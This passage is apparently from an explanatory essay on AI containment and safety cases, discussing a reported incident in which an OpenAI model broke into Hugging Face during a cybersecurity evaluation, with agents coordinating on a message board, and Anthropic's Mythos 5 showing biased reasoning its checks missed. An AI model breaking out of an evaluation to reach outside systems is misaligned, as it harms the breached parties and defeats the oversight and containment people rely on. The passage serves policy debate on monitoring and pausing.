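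Critics doubt that better containment is enough. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz argues that the faults lie in training and that nobody knows how to fix them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers worry that leading companies are building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety practices and that many incidents may go unreported.

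Anthropic's own findings support part of this criticism. It could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, which makes this failure easier to detect than a new one.

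How long a pause should last depends on what the safety case must show. If it only has to show that the models are contained, a company can stop its hacking tests, verify the isolation and resume within weeks, as Anthropic did. If it must show that the models behave well when containment fails, neither company can yet do so, and critics have a stronger case for delaying more capable models. Stopping the tests while continuing to release models would be the worst combination, because the companies would know less about the models they were selling.

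OpenAI could also have imposed a narrower restriction by removing the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. Without them, OpenAI would have lost little information about what its models could already do, but more about whether a new model could do better. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they give it to a model.
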